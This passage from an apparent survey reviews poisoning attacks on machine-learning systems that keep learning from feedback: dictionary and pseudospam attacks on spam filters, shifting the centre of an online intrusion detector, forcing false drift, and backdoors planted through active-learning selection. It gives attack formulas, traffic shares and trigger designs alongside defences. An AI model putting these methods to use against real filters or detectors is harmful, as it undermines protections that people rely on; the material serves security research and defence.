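Labelling messages by hand doesn't help by itself, because the correct label for attack mail is the one the attacker wants. A person could still leave suspicious messages out of the training data. After the 2008 paper appeared, Justin Mason, a co-author of earlier research on such attacks, suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that the project might adopt RONI. In the same thread, Van Gasse (2008) wrote that choosing training messages by hand was already something similar, "just intuitively". Choosing by hand might work against a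 message containing 90,000 unrelated words. A focused attack is harder to spot, because it can look like ordinary spam that mentions some company names. Barreno doubted that any but the most sophisticated users could tell which spam would damage a filter.

A third policy is to train only on the filter's mistakes. Nelson and colleagues thought that an attacker could write messages that the current filter misclassifies and that also poison the next version, but they did not test this policy. The scoring formula suggests that training only on mistakes would slow down a simple dictionary attack. More than 80% of the words in the English dictionary never occur in the TREC corpus. If such a word first appears in the attack, its score is 0.75 after one attack message and about 0.95 after ten. The filter would soon correctly classify further copies of the same message as spam, so it would not train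 on them. The attacker could vary the word list, but then each word would appear in fewer messages.

Nelson also considered a "pseudospam" attack, which uses mail that a reviewer might reasonably accept as legitimate. The spammer sends harmless text, such as passages from newspapers or books, with the same kind of headers as the later advertisements. If users label these messages as legitimate, the filter learns to treat those headers as evidence of legitimate mail. When pseudospam made up about 1% of the training set, the filter missed more than 80% of the spammer's later messages, up from about 10% before the attack.

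The correct label for the attack messages is unclear, because their text is harmless but nobody asked for it. Labelling them as spam also did some damage. As their number grew, the filter missed or was unsure about nearly 15% of ordinary spam.

### What spammers have done in practice

Before the 2008 study, people who built spam filters had argued for years about whether poisoning was a real problem. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the dispute over "Bayesian" filters, which combine word probabilities as SpamBayes does. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said poisoning worked. Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, whose systems were Bayesian, said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, since he developed the Bayesian filter POPFile.

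Part of the disagreement came from treating two attacks as one. Some spammers add innocent words to an advertisement to get it delivered, while others poison the filter to change how it judges later mail. Graham had argued in 2002 that spammers would fail because the most innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends, differ for each recipient and are unknown to outsiders. This is a good argument against the first attack, but a weaker one against the dictionary attack, a form of poisoning in which the attacker includes tens of thousands of words and needs only some of them to appear in the victim's mail.

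Published tests gave conflicting results. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam used for training. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. A year later, Lowd and Meek found that retraining protected a filter against spam padded with innocent words, even when attackers had contaminated the retraining data.

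Graham-Cumming also tested poisoning that favours the spammer. The attacker floods the filter with spam messages that each contain one random eight-letter word. These increase the total amount of spam, so each real spam word appears in a smaller share of it and its score falls. The filter retrained on every message, using its own verdicts as labels. After 341,700 extra messages, its detection rate fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, and 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through. An operator could prevent even this drop by deleting rare words from the database. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

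Reports from the field over the next few years mostly fit that judgement. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, the mailing-list post that suggested RONI, said spammers had not visibly used the 2004 attack in the four years since its publication. Mason also wondered how large the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message. Nelson's dissertation reproduces four messages that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, all long strings of words with no sales pitch. Nelson thought they might be attempts at poisoning, though they could also have been botched attempts at evasion. Either way, Nelson had not seen them in the numbers needed to affect a large provider such as Gmail.

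Large providers have instead reported attacks that use false labels. The false "not spam" votes that Ramachandran and colleagues studied let spammers keep using their addresses for longer. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts at one webmail provider as probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Bursztein wrote in May 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge quantities of spam to Gmail as legitimate. The account does not say whether any of the large attempts mentioned earlier changed what Gmail delivered, so it is stronger evidence that attackers try this than that it works.

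Spammers might prefer false votes to dictionary attacks because a false vote directly helps their own mail. A dictionary attack helps them only if users lose patience with the filter, and users of a large webmail service can't easily switch it off. An attacker would also need an enormous amount of mail to make up 1% of such a service's training data.

Bursztein recommended limiting how much of the training data a small group of users or IP addresses can supply, running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to look for unexpected changes, and testing the new classifier on a curated set of known attacks and normal messages, which it must pass before launch. This last check resembles RONI applied to a whole update at once, and takes much less computation than testing every message. It should catch a dictionary attack, which disrupts the filtering of many kinds of mail,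 but could miss a focused attack on a message unlike anything in the set.

Gmail still relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback" to catch spam, a Google spokesperson told the Daily Dot. Some businesses now openly sell artificial feedback, which they call email warm-up. In a listing on Google's Workspace site updated in November 2025, WarmInbox offered to simulate opens, clicks and replies from a network of inboxes to keep a customer's mail out of the spam folder. It is unclear whether this changes what Gmail's filter learns. Google has acted against some of these services. Growbots, a sales-email company, told customers that Google considers warm-up tools connected through its programming interface a breach of its terms. Saleshandy, another vendor, announced in *We are shutting down our email warm-up services for Google accounts* that it was closing its service after a notice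 from Google.

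## Detectors that follow a slowly shifted stream

Spam filters learn from messages that people, sometimes including spammers, have marked as spam or legitimate. Many intrusion detectors have no such labels. They learn what ordinary traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something differs too much from it, so they can catch attacks nobody has seen before. Because ordinary traffic changes, these detectors keep relearning it from whatever they have recently let through. An attacker can therefore send slightly unusual traffic, wait for the detector to adjust, and then send something slightly more unusual.

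In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how much an attacker can achieve this way against one of the simplest detectors.

### How an attacker moves the centre

The detector represents each request to a web server as a point, for instance by counting the short byte sequences in it. The average of the training points is the centre, c. The detector raises an alarm for any request x that lies further than a fixed radius r from the centre:

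‖x − c‖ > r

Several intrusion detection systems use this method because it needs little computation. With suitable hardware it can process more than three gigabits of traffic per second.

When a new point falls inside the sphere, the detector moves the centre towards it. Points outside the sphere raise an alarm and don't move the centre. In effect, the detector gives every point it accepts the label "normal", and no reviewer checks those labels. The radius stays fixed, usually at a value operators set by hand after looking at false alarms. Kloft and Laskov warn that a self-adjusting radius would give attackers a second target.

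How far the centre moves depends on how much history the detector keeps. If it has seen n points and keeps them all, the update is

c′ = c + (x − c)/(n + 1)

and n then grows by one, so each new point counts for less than the one before. If the detector holds n fixed, the update is

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

and a new point always moves the centre by the same fraction of its distance. The influence of old points then fades.

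Suppose the attacker has a harmful request A that lies outside the sphere. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can add requests but not alter existing ones, and knows both the method and the current centre. That is realistic, because anyone who can watch the protected server's traffic can compute roughly the same average. A request outside the sphere has no effect on the centre, and one well inside moves it only a little. The best poisoning point therefore lies exactly on the boundary, in the direction of A:

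x = c + r·a

Here a is the unit vector pointing from the original centre towards A. The boundary moves with the centre, so the attacker can place each new point slightly further out until A falls inside the sphere. Under both update rules, the attacker does best overall by taking the largest possible step each time. Against other learners, it may work better to plan the whole sequence in advance, which researchers treat as a control problem.

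Let D be the distance that the centre has moved towards A, measured in radii. If the detector keeps all its history, the attack points move the centre by 1/(n + 1), then 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points these steps add up to at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. If n is fixed, every step is 1/n and D = i/n. The table shows roughly how many points an attacker needs against a centre built on 1,000 points, if all the new traffic comes from the attacker.

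| Shift of the centre, in radii | All history kept | Fixed step of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 |

Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if the detector keeps all its history. The top two rows are the smallest and largest distances in Kloft and Laskov's tests with real attacks, and there keeping all the history raises the attacker's effort by less than 10%. The protection looks good in the bottom row, but a shift of three radii is unrealistic. It would move the sphere completely clear of the original traffic, and the detector would be rejecting every normal request long before the attacker finished.

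Keeping every past point also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic. Suppose ordinary traffic settles at a new average still inside the sphere. A detector with 20,000 points in memory needs another 20,000 to move its centre halfway there, while one with a fixed step of 1/1,000 needs about 700. Kloft and Laskov therefore consider the exponential result of little practical use, since a detector that keeps every point largely loses the ability to adapt.

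A detector with limited memory can also discard an old point each time a new one arrives. Discarding the oldest point or a random one gives the attacker about the same steady progress as the fixed step. Another rule discards the new point's nearest neighbour, to preserve the variety of the stored points. Kloft and Laskov tested this rule on artificial data, with 100 stored points and 500 attack steps. The centre still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. With many dimensions, the rule was less secure than the fixed step, because even nearest neighbours are far apart in such data and replacing one with an attack point can move the average a long way. Web traffic has many dimensions, with about 250 needed to capture 99% of the variation in samples of 1,000 requests.

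### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

Most attackers have to compete with ordinary users. Suppose a fraction ν of the points come from the attacker, and the rest come from users whose average stays at the original centre. Under the fixed-step rule, an attack point moves the centre 1/n of a radius towards the target, while an ordinary point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is

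[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n

The centre therefore moves quickly at first, slows down, and stops where the two forces balance:

D = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.053 radii, and one with 20% can move it by 0.25. Moving it by three radii would take 75% of the traffic. The centre approaches the limit fairly quickly. With n = 1,000 and a 5% share, it moves half the possible distance after about 730 points, only about 36 of them from the attacker.

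A limit that holds however long an attack lasts is a stronger guarantee than an exponential increase in the effort required. But it depends on ordinary traffic staying the same on average, and detectors of this kind exist because that average changes. If ordinary traffic drifts towards A, it stops pulling the centre back to where it was. The attacker's share of traffic can vary too. Traffic depends strongly on the time of day, so someone who sends 5% of a site's daily requests could be sending a much larger share at four in the morning. If a detector updates on every request with n = 1,000, daytime traffic has little influence on the centre after a few thousand overnight requests.

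### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute and sampled 2,950 of them. They used Metasploit, a security testing toolkit, to generate 69 harmful requests, which were examples of 20 known attacks. The detector represented each request by its three-byte sequences.

In one experiment, the detector stored 250 requests, and each new request replaced its nearest neighbour. The attacker supplied all the new traffic. The attacks succeeded after replacing between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88 of them. They progressed about half as fast as the simple fixed-step formula predicts, partly because the ideal poisoning point seldom corresponds to a valid request. The researchers approximated that point by joining pieces of normal requests, and suggested hiding the result in a part of the request that web servers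 ignore. Such requests can become very long and therefore conspicuous, like the dictionary messages that poison spam filters.

A further experiment tested the limit for attackers who supply only part of the traffic. The researchers trained the detector on 1,000 normal requests and set its radius to reject 0.1% of normal traffic. They then measured how far each attack lay outside the boundary and calculated the share of traffic an attacker would have to supply to bring it inside. The easiest attack to bring inside, on a program called WebAdmin, lay 0.058 radii outside the boundary and required 5.5% of the traffic. The hardest, which exploited a feature of Microsoft's IIS web server, lay 0.179 radii outside and required 15.2%.

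Simulations against the fixed-step detector agreed closely with these figures. The IIS attack failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. The WebAdmin attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

Kloft and Laskov argue that an attacker would need exorbitant resources to reach such shares on a highly visible site. On a small site, the attacker could need very few. The institute received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have needed to add between 840 and 2,600 a day. Even 2,600 a day is only one request every 33 seconds, which any home computer could manage.

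### Stopping when false alarms rise

The simple limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting ordinary requests as the sphere moves. In practice, some of these requests end up outside the sphere and can no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker's share of the accepted points grows and the centre moves faster.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the rate of false alarms. If it rises above a set level α, the operators restore an earlier, safe version of the detector, and they can also switch off updating. The expected shift is then at most

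[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii. The simpler formula gave 0.053, so the alarm limit does not reduce what the attacker can achieve below that. It does prevent the runaway that would follow if the detector rejected more and more ordinary traffic. An attacker with enough traffic might never reach the alarm limit, because the attacks in these tests needed a shift of less than a fifth of a radius.

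To set a limit on false alarms, the researchers simulated attacks with different shares of traffic and measured how often the detector rejected 500 requests that they knew to be normal. They settled on a limit of 0.5%, which is only two or three requests in a sample of 500, so an operator would want a much larger sample before acting on it. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new traffic for perhaps 24 hours and using it to update the detector only once there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence. This makes online learning slower but allows each update to be checked, as batch retraining does.

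On a live system, somebody has to check which alarms are false, so this defence again relies on reviewers. An attacker might also be able to send strange but harmless requests that push the false-alarm rate over the limit and stop the detector from updating. Kloft and Laskov mention junk traffic that causes false alarms but leave it out of their analysis.

Another defence cleans the data before training. Cretu and colleagues proposed in 2008 to train many small models on separate parts of the data and discard anything that some of them flagged as anomalous. This removed small numbers of attacks that had entered the training data by accident. They later extended the method to detectors that keep learning. Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows the small models can design points that all of them accept and use them to poison the next model.

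Programs that automatically write attack signatures, the patterns that identify known attacks, are vulnerable in a similar way. People cannot write signatures quickly enough to stop a fast-spreading worm, so these programs learn them from samples of the attack. The attacker wrote those samples and can use them to mislead the program, as Newsome, Karp and Song demonstrated in 2006.

### False drift and hidden drift

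Some systems use a drift detector, a separate program that looks for signs that the stream has changed, instead of adjusting after every case. When the detector finds early signs, it issues a warning, and the system starts storing recent cases and training a replacement model on them. If the signs get stronger, the system switches to the replacement. This avoids a lot of unnecessary retraining, but a false alarm can cause the system to replace a good model with a worse one.

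*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) examines what happens when an attacker causes the apparent change in a data stream. It distinguishes real drift, in which the correct label for a given kind of case changes, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of cases changes. An outsider can produce virtual drift without any wrong labels by sending more of one kind of case, and this can set off a drift detector.

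Many drift detectors monitor the model's error rate. Suppose a filter normally gets 2% of reviewed messages wrong, or 20 in 1,000. An attacker adds 50 harmless messages that the filter is likely to block. If it blocks them all and reviewers correctly label them harmless, the error rate rises to 70 in 1,050, or 6.7%. Other users' messages haven't changed, but the detector may signal a change, and the system then trains a new filter on recent messages. The attacker's 50 messages make up nearly 5% of that data but would have been a negligible part of the full history.

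Even if the new filter learns nothing harmful from those messages, it has been trained on less data and may be less accurate for a while. Repeated false alarms also use up computing time. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that an attack could paralyse a system completely while it recovers.

An attacker may instead want the system to miss a real change. Suppose a new kind of spam pushes the filter's errors up to 60 in 1,000. The spammer could add 2,000 old-fashioned messages that the filter already classifies correctly. The error rate would fall back to 60 in 3,000, or 2%, and the drift detector would not raise an alarm. As before, every label is correct. This would work only if the added messages get labels, so a selection rule that favours difficult cases would make the attack harder.

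Korycki and Krawczyk describe a more aggressive version, in which the attacker's cases contradict the real change. The model then has to learn two opposing patterns at once, which slows or prevents its adaptation.

The attack can also waste the review budget. Cases that seem to belong to a new pattern look worth labelling, so a system that can get only a few labels will send them to reviewers. The reviewers may well recognise these cases as hostile, but only after spending time on them.

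Korycki and Krawczyk divide these attacks into two types:

- Instance-based attacks insert separate corrupted cases, with wrong labels or altered features. According to the paper, they do not cause false drift signals, but they can distort the response to a real change. Ordinary noise filters may catch them if there are only a few.
- Concept-based attacks insert a group of similar cases that together look like a new pattern. The attacker needs to know much more about the stream, but can both trigger false signals and block adaptation to real change. Filters that look for isolated oddities will miss them.

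The researchers distinguish attacks from real drift by assuming that real drift becomes more and more common as the stream goes on, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small part of it. That assumption may be reasonable for short bursts, but it is less convincing for the slow attack on a centre, which continues steadily and looks just like gradual drift.

### A drift detector built to resist poisoning

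Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of its data and can reconstruct cases from it. If the stream changes, the network reconstructs new cases less accurately. The detector calculates the average reconstruction error for each small batch of cases and tracks its trend. It then tests statistically whether the earlier trend helps predict the next one, and signals drift if it does not.

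The network itself learns from the stream, so an attacker could poison it too. The researchers added two protections. One reduces the influence of extreme cases on each training step, and the other gives the network a model of noise and lets it switch off inputs that appear corrupted.

They compared this detector with five established ones on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million cases each, including two sets of network attack data. For the instance-based attacks, they mislabeled a random 5% to 25% of cases. For the concept-based attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 cases each.

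When 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, the established detectors still gave acceptable results, but at higher rates many of them led to classifiers that were close to guessing. The paper reports that all five did worse than random guessing under the heaviest concept-based attacks. This effect is surprisingly large, because 100 groups of 250 make only 25,000 cases, which is at most about 2.5% of a stream and less than 0.3% of the longest one.

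The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack. On a well-known intrusion dataset, it scored 0.76 for robustness to concept-based attacks, while the other detectors scored between 0.35 and 0.47. When only 5% to 30% of the cases had labels, its average score fell to 0.68, and theirs fell to between 0.19 and 0.28. These scores are safer to read as a ranking than as amounts, because the paper defines the measure as a relative loss of performance, which should make low scores better, but its tables treat high scores as better.

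Results were clearer in tests with one protection at a time, where limiting the influence of extreme cases helped more against wrong labels and the noise model helped more against artificial groups.

These results provide little evidence about correct-label attacks. The instance-based attacks changed the labels, and the artificial groups came from standard data generators. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew how the new detector worked and chose cases that it would reconstruct well.

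### Malware detectors with 50 labels a month

Malware detectors face constant drift and depend on analysts to keep up with it. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of apps and did not update it. Within six months, its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

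Their remedy is monthly active learning, in which analysts label the new apps for which the detector's predictions are most uncertain. The researchers tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month. Fifty labels cover about 1% of the month's apps.

To measure uncertainty, the detector first learns to place similar apps close together. Malware from the same family should end up very close, different families fairly close, and harmless apps well away from both. For each new app, the detector makes a provisional decision and compares it with the labels of the app's nearest neighbours. If the neighbours' labels differ from the decision or from each other, the app gets a high uncertainty score and goes to an analyst. An app that closely resembles known malware gets a low score, so no analyst sees it.

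The table shows the average share of malware that this detector missed in two collections of apps.

| Labels per month | Missed, 2013–2018 apps | Missed, 2020–2021 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 21.5% |

On the older apps, the detector reached an F1 score of 89% with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needed 400 to reach the same score. On the newer apps, it still missed more than a quarter of the malware, even with 200 labels a month, though earlier methods did worse.

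The researchers used verdicts from the scanning service VirusTotal in place of real analysts, assuming the verdicts become correct over time. Analysts who see a new kind of malware in its first month would have less information.

In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware that the new detector missed. Neither the new detector nor the best earlier method caught any Mecor apps that month. The new detector sent some of them to the simulated analysts for labeling, and its F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The earlier method, which used ordinary uncertainty sampling, never selected a Mecor app, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year. A malware writer who could keep new samples out of the review queue would get the same benefit, though nobody arranged it in this case.

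Chen and colleagues describe how a malware writer could submit apps designed to make the detector uncertain, so that analysts review them and label them correctly. Over time, these labels could shift the detector's boundary until it accepts other malware. If analysts label 50 apps a month, ten such apps would account for a fifth of the new labels but only about 0.2% of the month's apps.

The way the detector trains might make this worse. Each month, it continues training from the previous month's model instead of starting afresh. Chen and colleagues found that this works better, because the model gets the newly labelled apps most wrong, so they influence the update most. Without that emphasis, a few dozen new apps would have little influence among tens of thousands of old ones. But an attacker's apps would presumably gain the same influence, just as an attack point has more influence over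 a centre with a fixed step size than with full history.

Chen and colleagues did not run such an attack, but they wrote that all active-learning methods in the literature share this risk and that defending against it is an open problem.

Removing the analysts would not solve the problem. DroidEvolver, an earlier detector, used its own verdicts as labels to avoid manual work, and other researchers later found that it quickly poisoned itself, with no attacker involved. More recent work, such as CITADEL (2025), still relies on analysts to label a small number of apps each month. The automatic labels that Minnei and colleagues (2026) used to save analysts' time carry a similar risk. An app that the detector misclassifies with high confidence could enter the training data unreviewed and with the wrong label, as a poisoned request does when it falls just inside the sphere.

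## Inputs built to be chosen for labelling

Under uncertainty sampling, anyone who can make the model unsure about an input has a good chance of getting that input into the training data. Chen and colleagues warned that malware writers could submit apps designed to make a detector unsure, so that analysts label them and the detector retrains on them. They did not try this, but other researchers have tried versions of it on images.

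For such an attack to work, three things have to happen:

- The selection rule picks the input.
- An honest reviewer gives it the label the attacker wants.
- Training on the labelled input changes the model as the attacker intended.

It is hard to make an input that is selected for labelling, is easy to label, and contains a pattern the model will learn. An input halfway between two classes will probably be selected, but a reviewer may not know what to call it. A photo of a dog with a bright square in one corner is easy to label, but the model may classify it as a dog with such high confidence that it is never selected for review. Faint noise won't interfere with labelling, but it may be too weak for the model to learn.

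### Points on the decision boundary

Attacks on selection rules go back at least to *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012). In the 2014 paper *Adversarial Active Learning*, Miller and colleagues attacked a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. The classifier is least sure about inputs on the line, so uncertainty sampling picks those. In each round of labelling, the attacker added the input near the line that would lower accuracy most once labelled.

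A group led by a different Miller criticised this experiment in *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017). They pointed out that the attacker knew the selection rule, the exact position of the line after every round, and the true distribution of inputs and labels. They called the last assumption wholly unrealistic, since anyone who knew that distribution could work out the best possible classifier directly. They also concluded that the attack relied on reviewers mislabelling some of the attacker's inputs.

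The 2017 group then tried an attack without reviewer errors, so every label agreed with the best possible dividing line. Their attacker still knew the labelled data, the unlabelled pool and the classifier's current line. The classifier started with ten labelled points from two overlapping clusters, and 190 more were available for labelling. In each round, the attacker projected the existing points onto the current line and added the projected point whose label would help the classifier least.

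In one trial of this simple case, nine such labels visibly tilted the classifier's line away from the best one. In ten further trials, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 labels, but the classifier then recovered. Once its line was nearly right, the attacker's points could help it, because a correct label shows which side of the line a point belongs on.

The delay was much longer when the classifier had to tell handwritten fives from sixes, using 784 pixels instead of two coordinates. However, some of the attacker's images looked like a five and a six printed on top of each other. Another classifier, trained on the whole dataset, labelled these images, so the experiment doesn't show what a person would have called them. Miller and colleagues noted that reviewers may reject an input they cannot confidently classify. They also found that a mixed selection rule, which did not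 always choose the most uncertain input, greatly weakened the attack.

An outsider would struggle to get the knowledge either attack requires. The line between classes moves after every label, so the attacker would have to send test inputs to find it again before the next label. The number of test inputs needed grows with the number of features, and text or image classifiers can have tens of thousands of features.

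### Different images with the same features

Developers who have few labelled examples often take a public network trained on other data and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers. They then train only a small classifier on those numbers. The public network ResNet-50, for instance, produces 2,048 numbers per image. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, showed that outsiders can exploit this setup. Their attacker knows which public extractor the developer chose, but not the classifier trained on top of it or the selection rule.

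The attacker adds faint noise to photos of different subjects, such as birds, horses and dogs, until the extractor gives them all nearly the same features. Müller and Böttinger call this a feature collision. A person still sees a bird or a horse, but the classifier receives effectively the same input for every photo.

Reviewers correctly label one of these photos "bird", the next "horse" and the next "dog". If the photos come equally from ten classes, the classifier can do no better than give each class a probability of 10%, which is the most uncertain prediction possible. Labels normally make a model more certain about similar inputs, but these labels, though correct, help to keep it uncertain, so uncertainty sampling selects more photos of this kind for labelling.

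In the tests, the classifier started with 20 labelled examples and requested labels for 500 more. The attacker had put 500 altered inputs into the pool. On STL-10, a collection of small photos, these made up about 13% of the pool but received all 500 labels, and accuracy fell from 86% to 35%. Across two image collections and one set of spoken commands, the attacker's inputs received between 83% and 100% of the labels, though they made up less than 2% of the pool in two of the three.

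The damage to accuracy varied more. When the classifier for STL-10 had two layers instead of one, its accuracy fell only from 84% to 70%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the one-layer classifier's accuracy fell from 43% to 27%. Part of the loss probably came from wasted labels. When all 500 labels went to the attacker's inputs, the classifier had only its original 20 ordinary examples to learn from.

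Müller and Böttinger simulated the reviewers by automatically giving every altered input the label of the original. They found one effective defence: retraining the extractor together with the classifier, which completely removed the attack's effect in their experiments. But this takes much more computation and many more labelled examples, which developers who use active learning usually lack at the start. Until they have enough, the attacker can keep adding inputs.

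### A backdoor that attracts review

A developer would probably notice if accuracy fell by half, but a backdoor is harder to spot because the model keeps working normally on inputs without the trigger. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) presents a backdoor attack designed for systems that choose which inputs people label.

One example is a filter that blocks racist advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements that contain a faint trigger pattern. Reviewers correctly mark them as acceptable, and the filter learns to associate the pattern with acceptable advertisements. The attacker then adds the same pattern to racist advertisements, and the filter lets them through.

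The attacker in this study doesn't know the model's design or internal settings, but can submit inputs for possible labelling and ask the model to classify others. In the "grey-box" version, the attacker sees the model's confidence in each class and knows the rule that selects inputs for labelling. In the "black-box" version, the attacker sees only the predicted class and doesn't know the rule.

A small neural network generates the trigger. During training, the researchers penalised visible patterns, which a reviewer might notice, and patterns that left the target model too confident about the image, which would make it less likely to be selected for labelling. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see the model's confidence, so the researchers used its mistakes as a rough sign of uncertainty. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds triggers to many images that share the same correct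 label. Reviewers don't check the later images that exploit the backdoor, so the attacker can raise the success rate by making the trigger stronger in those.

The researchers tested the attack on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photos in 1,000 classes. The retrained model gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 90% of triggered images, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Triggered images made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

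That percentage understates the size of the attack. In one case the attacker contributed 778 images, all in a single class. An average ImageNet class has about 1,280 images, so 778 is about 60% of a normal class. The success rate was still reasonably high with 512 images, and it was higher when the attacker split them into two batches of 256 and the model retrained on each in turn.

The attack did less well on smaller images, for which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reported only the black-box version. After 50 rounds of retraining, average success was 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. The researchers found it harder to hide the noise in small images.

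An attacker would also need to send the target model many queries. The researchers allowed up to about 520,000 while training the trigger generator. They sometimes produced a good trigger with far fewer, but this depended heavily on the generator's starting state. Limiting queries or charging for them would make the attack harder or more expensive.

#### The test with human reviewers

Most research on these attacks assumes that reviewers will give the label the attacker wants. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested this assumption in June 2020 on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning platform that can send images to paid online workers. They attacked their own model, so no other customer was at risk.

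SageMaker's default rule sent an image to workers if its margin was below 0.5. All the triggered images qualified. The researchers had designed them for a stricter threshold of 0.3.

The workers saw 1,000 images, 210 of which contained a trigger. Three workers labelled each image by choosing one of five classes or "unsure", and collecting all 3,000 labels took under an hour. The triggered images showed Rottweilers, crayfish and recreational vehicles, and the other two classes were hummingbirds and great grey owls. Workers gave triggered images the label the attacker wanted 98.1% of the time, and gave clean images the correct label 99.1% of the time. All the failures on triggered images were "unsure" answers for crayfish.

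This is good evidence that the trigger didn't stop people from recognising the objects. But the task was easy, since few people would confuse a Rottweiler with a crayfish. The researchers deliberately didn't warn workers about tampering, because SageMaker's own guidelines had no such warning. A reviewer who expected attacks might look more closely and notice the pattern, which was visible when the researchers zoomed in. The researchers did not retrain the model on the workers' labels, but relied on their earlier simulations for that step.

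SageMaker automatically labelled images that the model classified confidently and added them to the training data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues noted that an attacker could exploit this by making triggered images that the model confidently assigns to the attacker's desired class, so that they never reach a reviewer. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, examined a related weakness in systems that learn from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. People check the unlabelled data less carefully, and Carlini could manipulate a model by adding malicious examples equal to 0.1% of the dataset.

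#### Training the model to ignore small changes

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested one defence, adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from more than 60% to between 15% and 23%, depending on the strength of the trigger. A 15% success rate is still useful to an attacker who can try many times. The defence also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 90%. For ImageNet, the available adversarially trained models lost at least 20% of their accuracy.

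### How much the selection rule adds

Some backdoors would work even if reviewers chose images at random, so researchers have to compare the selection rule with random selection to find out how much an attacker gains from it. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for an attack called ALA.

ALA assumes much more access than Double-Cross. The attacker has a full copy of the model as it stands before the next selection and can alter some of the new images before they enter the pool, but cannot change the original training data or the labels. ALA first finds images for which the model's uncertainty is already high and adds a trigger. It then repeatedly makes small changes to each image, such as blurring it or adding noise, and keeps the changes that increase the model's uncertainty.

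In one test on CIFAR-10, an attacker altered 0.5% of the pool of images, and simulated reviewers labelled 10% of the pool over ten equal rounds. Under random selection, the reviewers labelled about 9% of the altered images. When the system instead selected the images with the lowest top confidence, they labelled 96% of the altered images, all in the first round, where these made up nearly half of the batch.

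The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen label to images with the more effective of the study's two triggers.

| Images and altered share of the pool | Random selection | Smallest margin | Highest entropy | Lowest top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 16% | 30% | 44% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 20% | 38% | 48% | 52% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.5% | 18% | 22% | 29% | 34% |
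| Fashion-MNIST, 1% | 22% | 27% | 34% | 35% |
| SVHN, 0.5% | 65% | 77% | 93% | 88% |
| SVHN, 1% | 84% | 91% | 94% | 94% |

The best-known result is the 94% success rate on SVHN, but the same trigger reached 84% when images were chosen for labelling at random. The trigger was so easy to learn that the attack worked even when only about a tenth of the altered images received labels. The selection rule mattered far more on CIFAR-10, where it roughly tripled the success rate to about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the attack failed about two-thirds of the time even under the most vulnerable rule.

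Margin sampling was the most resistant of the three uncertainty rules, probably because ALA increases entropy and does not directly reduce the margin. With ten classes, an image can have high entropy without having a small margin. An attacker who knew that the system used margins could presumably aim for small margins, as the grey-box version of Double-Cross does.

The study's other trigger shows that getting selected isn't enough for an attack to succeed. On SVHN, the entropy rule picked all the altered images, but the success rate stayed at about 10%, roughly what a trigger with no effect would produce in a test with ten classes.

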